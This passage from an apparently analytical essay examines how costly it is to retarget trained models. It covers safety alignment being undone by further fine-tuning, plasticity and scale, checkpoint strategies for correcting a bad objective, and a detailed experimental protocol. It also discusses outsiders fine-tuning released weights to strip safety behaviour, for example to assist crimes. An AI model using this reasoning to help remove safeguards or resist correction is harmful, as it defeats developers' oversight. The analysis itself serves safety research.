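If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the safety data, a small disturbance changes the model's fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. This rule assumes that the model has trained on all the data together and that the data follow a particular statistical pattern. In practice, safety training comes last and doesn't include pretraining text, so the rule can't be expected to predict the actual size of the changes.

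*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples. According to the paper, the examples that most strongly pull an aligned model back toward its earlier behavior are those whose answers differ most from the model's predictions. These examples produce large gradients, and a developer could look for them before fine-tuning on outside data.

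### Weighing the costs against transfer, scale and repair

Some evidence supports the view that heavy optimization makes new objectives harder to learn. After overly long supervised fine-tuning, a model gained less from reinforcement learning. The multilingual models eventually learned Vietnamese less well, and the sweeping robot couldn't learn to push. Millidge's argument is a reason to expect more of this difficulty when developers optimize a system for a narrow reward.

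In language models, the benefits of transfer usually outweigh these effects. The multilingual decline was about one percent, while starting over means repeating all of pretraining. Small robot agents, by contrast, can learn a task from scratch in a few million steps and may know little beyond their old task, so starting over is quick and loses almost nothing. This probably explains why fresh networks so often do better in reinforcement learning experiments, and it is a reason not to apply those results to large models.

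Making a model larger helps preserve its plasticity, as long as the amount of training doesn't grow too quickly with size. The formula fitted to the multilingual models predicts that plasticity starts to decline at about 1,800 tokens per weight for a model with 1 billion weights, and 540 for one with 1 trillion. A developer who follows the guideline of 20 tokens per weight would stay far below both figures. Models with a few billion weights and very long pretraining are closer to the point of decline. The figure for 1 trillion weights is an extreme extrapolation. The formula also covers only pretraining, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of a long run of reinforcement learning.

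Repairs that take little compute can further reduce the training needed. Averaging an over-trained model with its base model recovered the performance lost to excessive fine-tuning, and replacing the critic removes outdated value predictions. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that policies trained on stored data have lost plasticity by the time they begin live practice. It remedies this by training a new, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy before practice begins. As with the similar method from Igl and colleagues, the new network inherits behaviour that the developer may want to change.

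The argument that a new objective will be costly to learn is strongest when the old training was narrow, the new objective conflicts with it, and the developer can't return to an earlier checkpoint. Long reinforcement learning on one reward could put a large language model in this position, but the available experiments on large models are too short or change too little to test this.

### A higher cost protects good and bad objectives alike

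If training makes a system harder to retarget, a bad objective becomes harder to correct and a good one harder for someone else to corrupt, for example by fine-tuning a released model to help with crimes. Ji and colleagues point out that publishing a model's weights carries more risk when this kind of corruption is easy.

Giving a system a new objective can cost its original developer less than it costs an outsider. The developer can go back to an early checkpoint and still has the training data, while an outsider usually has only the final weights. In the example with costs of 20 and 24, only the developer can get the lower cost. A developer could therefore make the released version hard to change and keep an adaptable one in reserve. This works only if the adaptable version stays secret and the developer discovers that the objective is bad while that version is still worth using.

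If Ji and colleagues are right that models return easily to pretraining behaviour, undoing safety training takes less training than adding it. The difficulty of making a model safer would then be a poor predictor of how well its safety will hold.

### A test protocol

No experiment described here measures the full retargeting cost of a large model. The schedule in URLB is a good starting point, since Laskin and colleagues saved checkpoints after 100,000, 500,000, 1 million and 2 million steps and gave each the same budget of 100,000 steps on the new reward. They also trained an agent from random weights for the same 100,000 steps, and scored everything against agents that had trained for 2 million steps on the task itself. A fuller test would go as follows:

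1. **Checkpoints.** Save copies at widely spaced points, including one from before the training stage under suspicion. For a language model, this means at least the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model midway through and at the end of reinforcement learning.
2. **New objectives.** Choose one close to the old objective, one unrelated to it and one opposed to it. Keep the prompts or the environment the same, so that only the reward changes. Before training, set the level that counts as success, and measure it on unseen cases, including some that look unlike the training situations.
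3. **Budget.** Give every copy the same maximum amount of training, and record when it first reaches the level. If it never does, report that instead of estimating when it would have. Tune the learning rate separately for each checkpoint.
4. **Controls.** Start each copy with a fresh optimizer and an empty replay buffer. Train a network from random weights if the budget allows it, or else do so at a smaller scale. Also train a copy of the last checkpoint further on the old objective, to find out how much its abilities drift without a change of objective.
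5. **Exploration.** To control for the exploration confounder, train further copies on one fixed set of good examples. If the late checkpoint keeps up on these but falls behind when it learns from its own attempts, its behaviour has become too narrow.
6. **Retained abilities.** Run the same tests before retargeting and at the point where each copy reaches the level. Include abilities that the new objective doesn't use, since those are the likeliest to suffer. Then measure how much training it takes to restore them.
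7. **Repairs.** Try the cheapest repairs on the late checkpoint, and add their computation to its cost.
8. **Repetition.** Run every comparison several times. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 5 units, ten runs per checkpoint can't reliably separate costs of 20 and 24, because the difference is only 1.8 times its standard error. With 25 runs it is 2.8 times.
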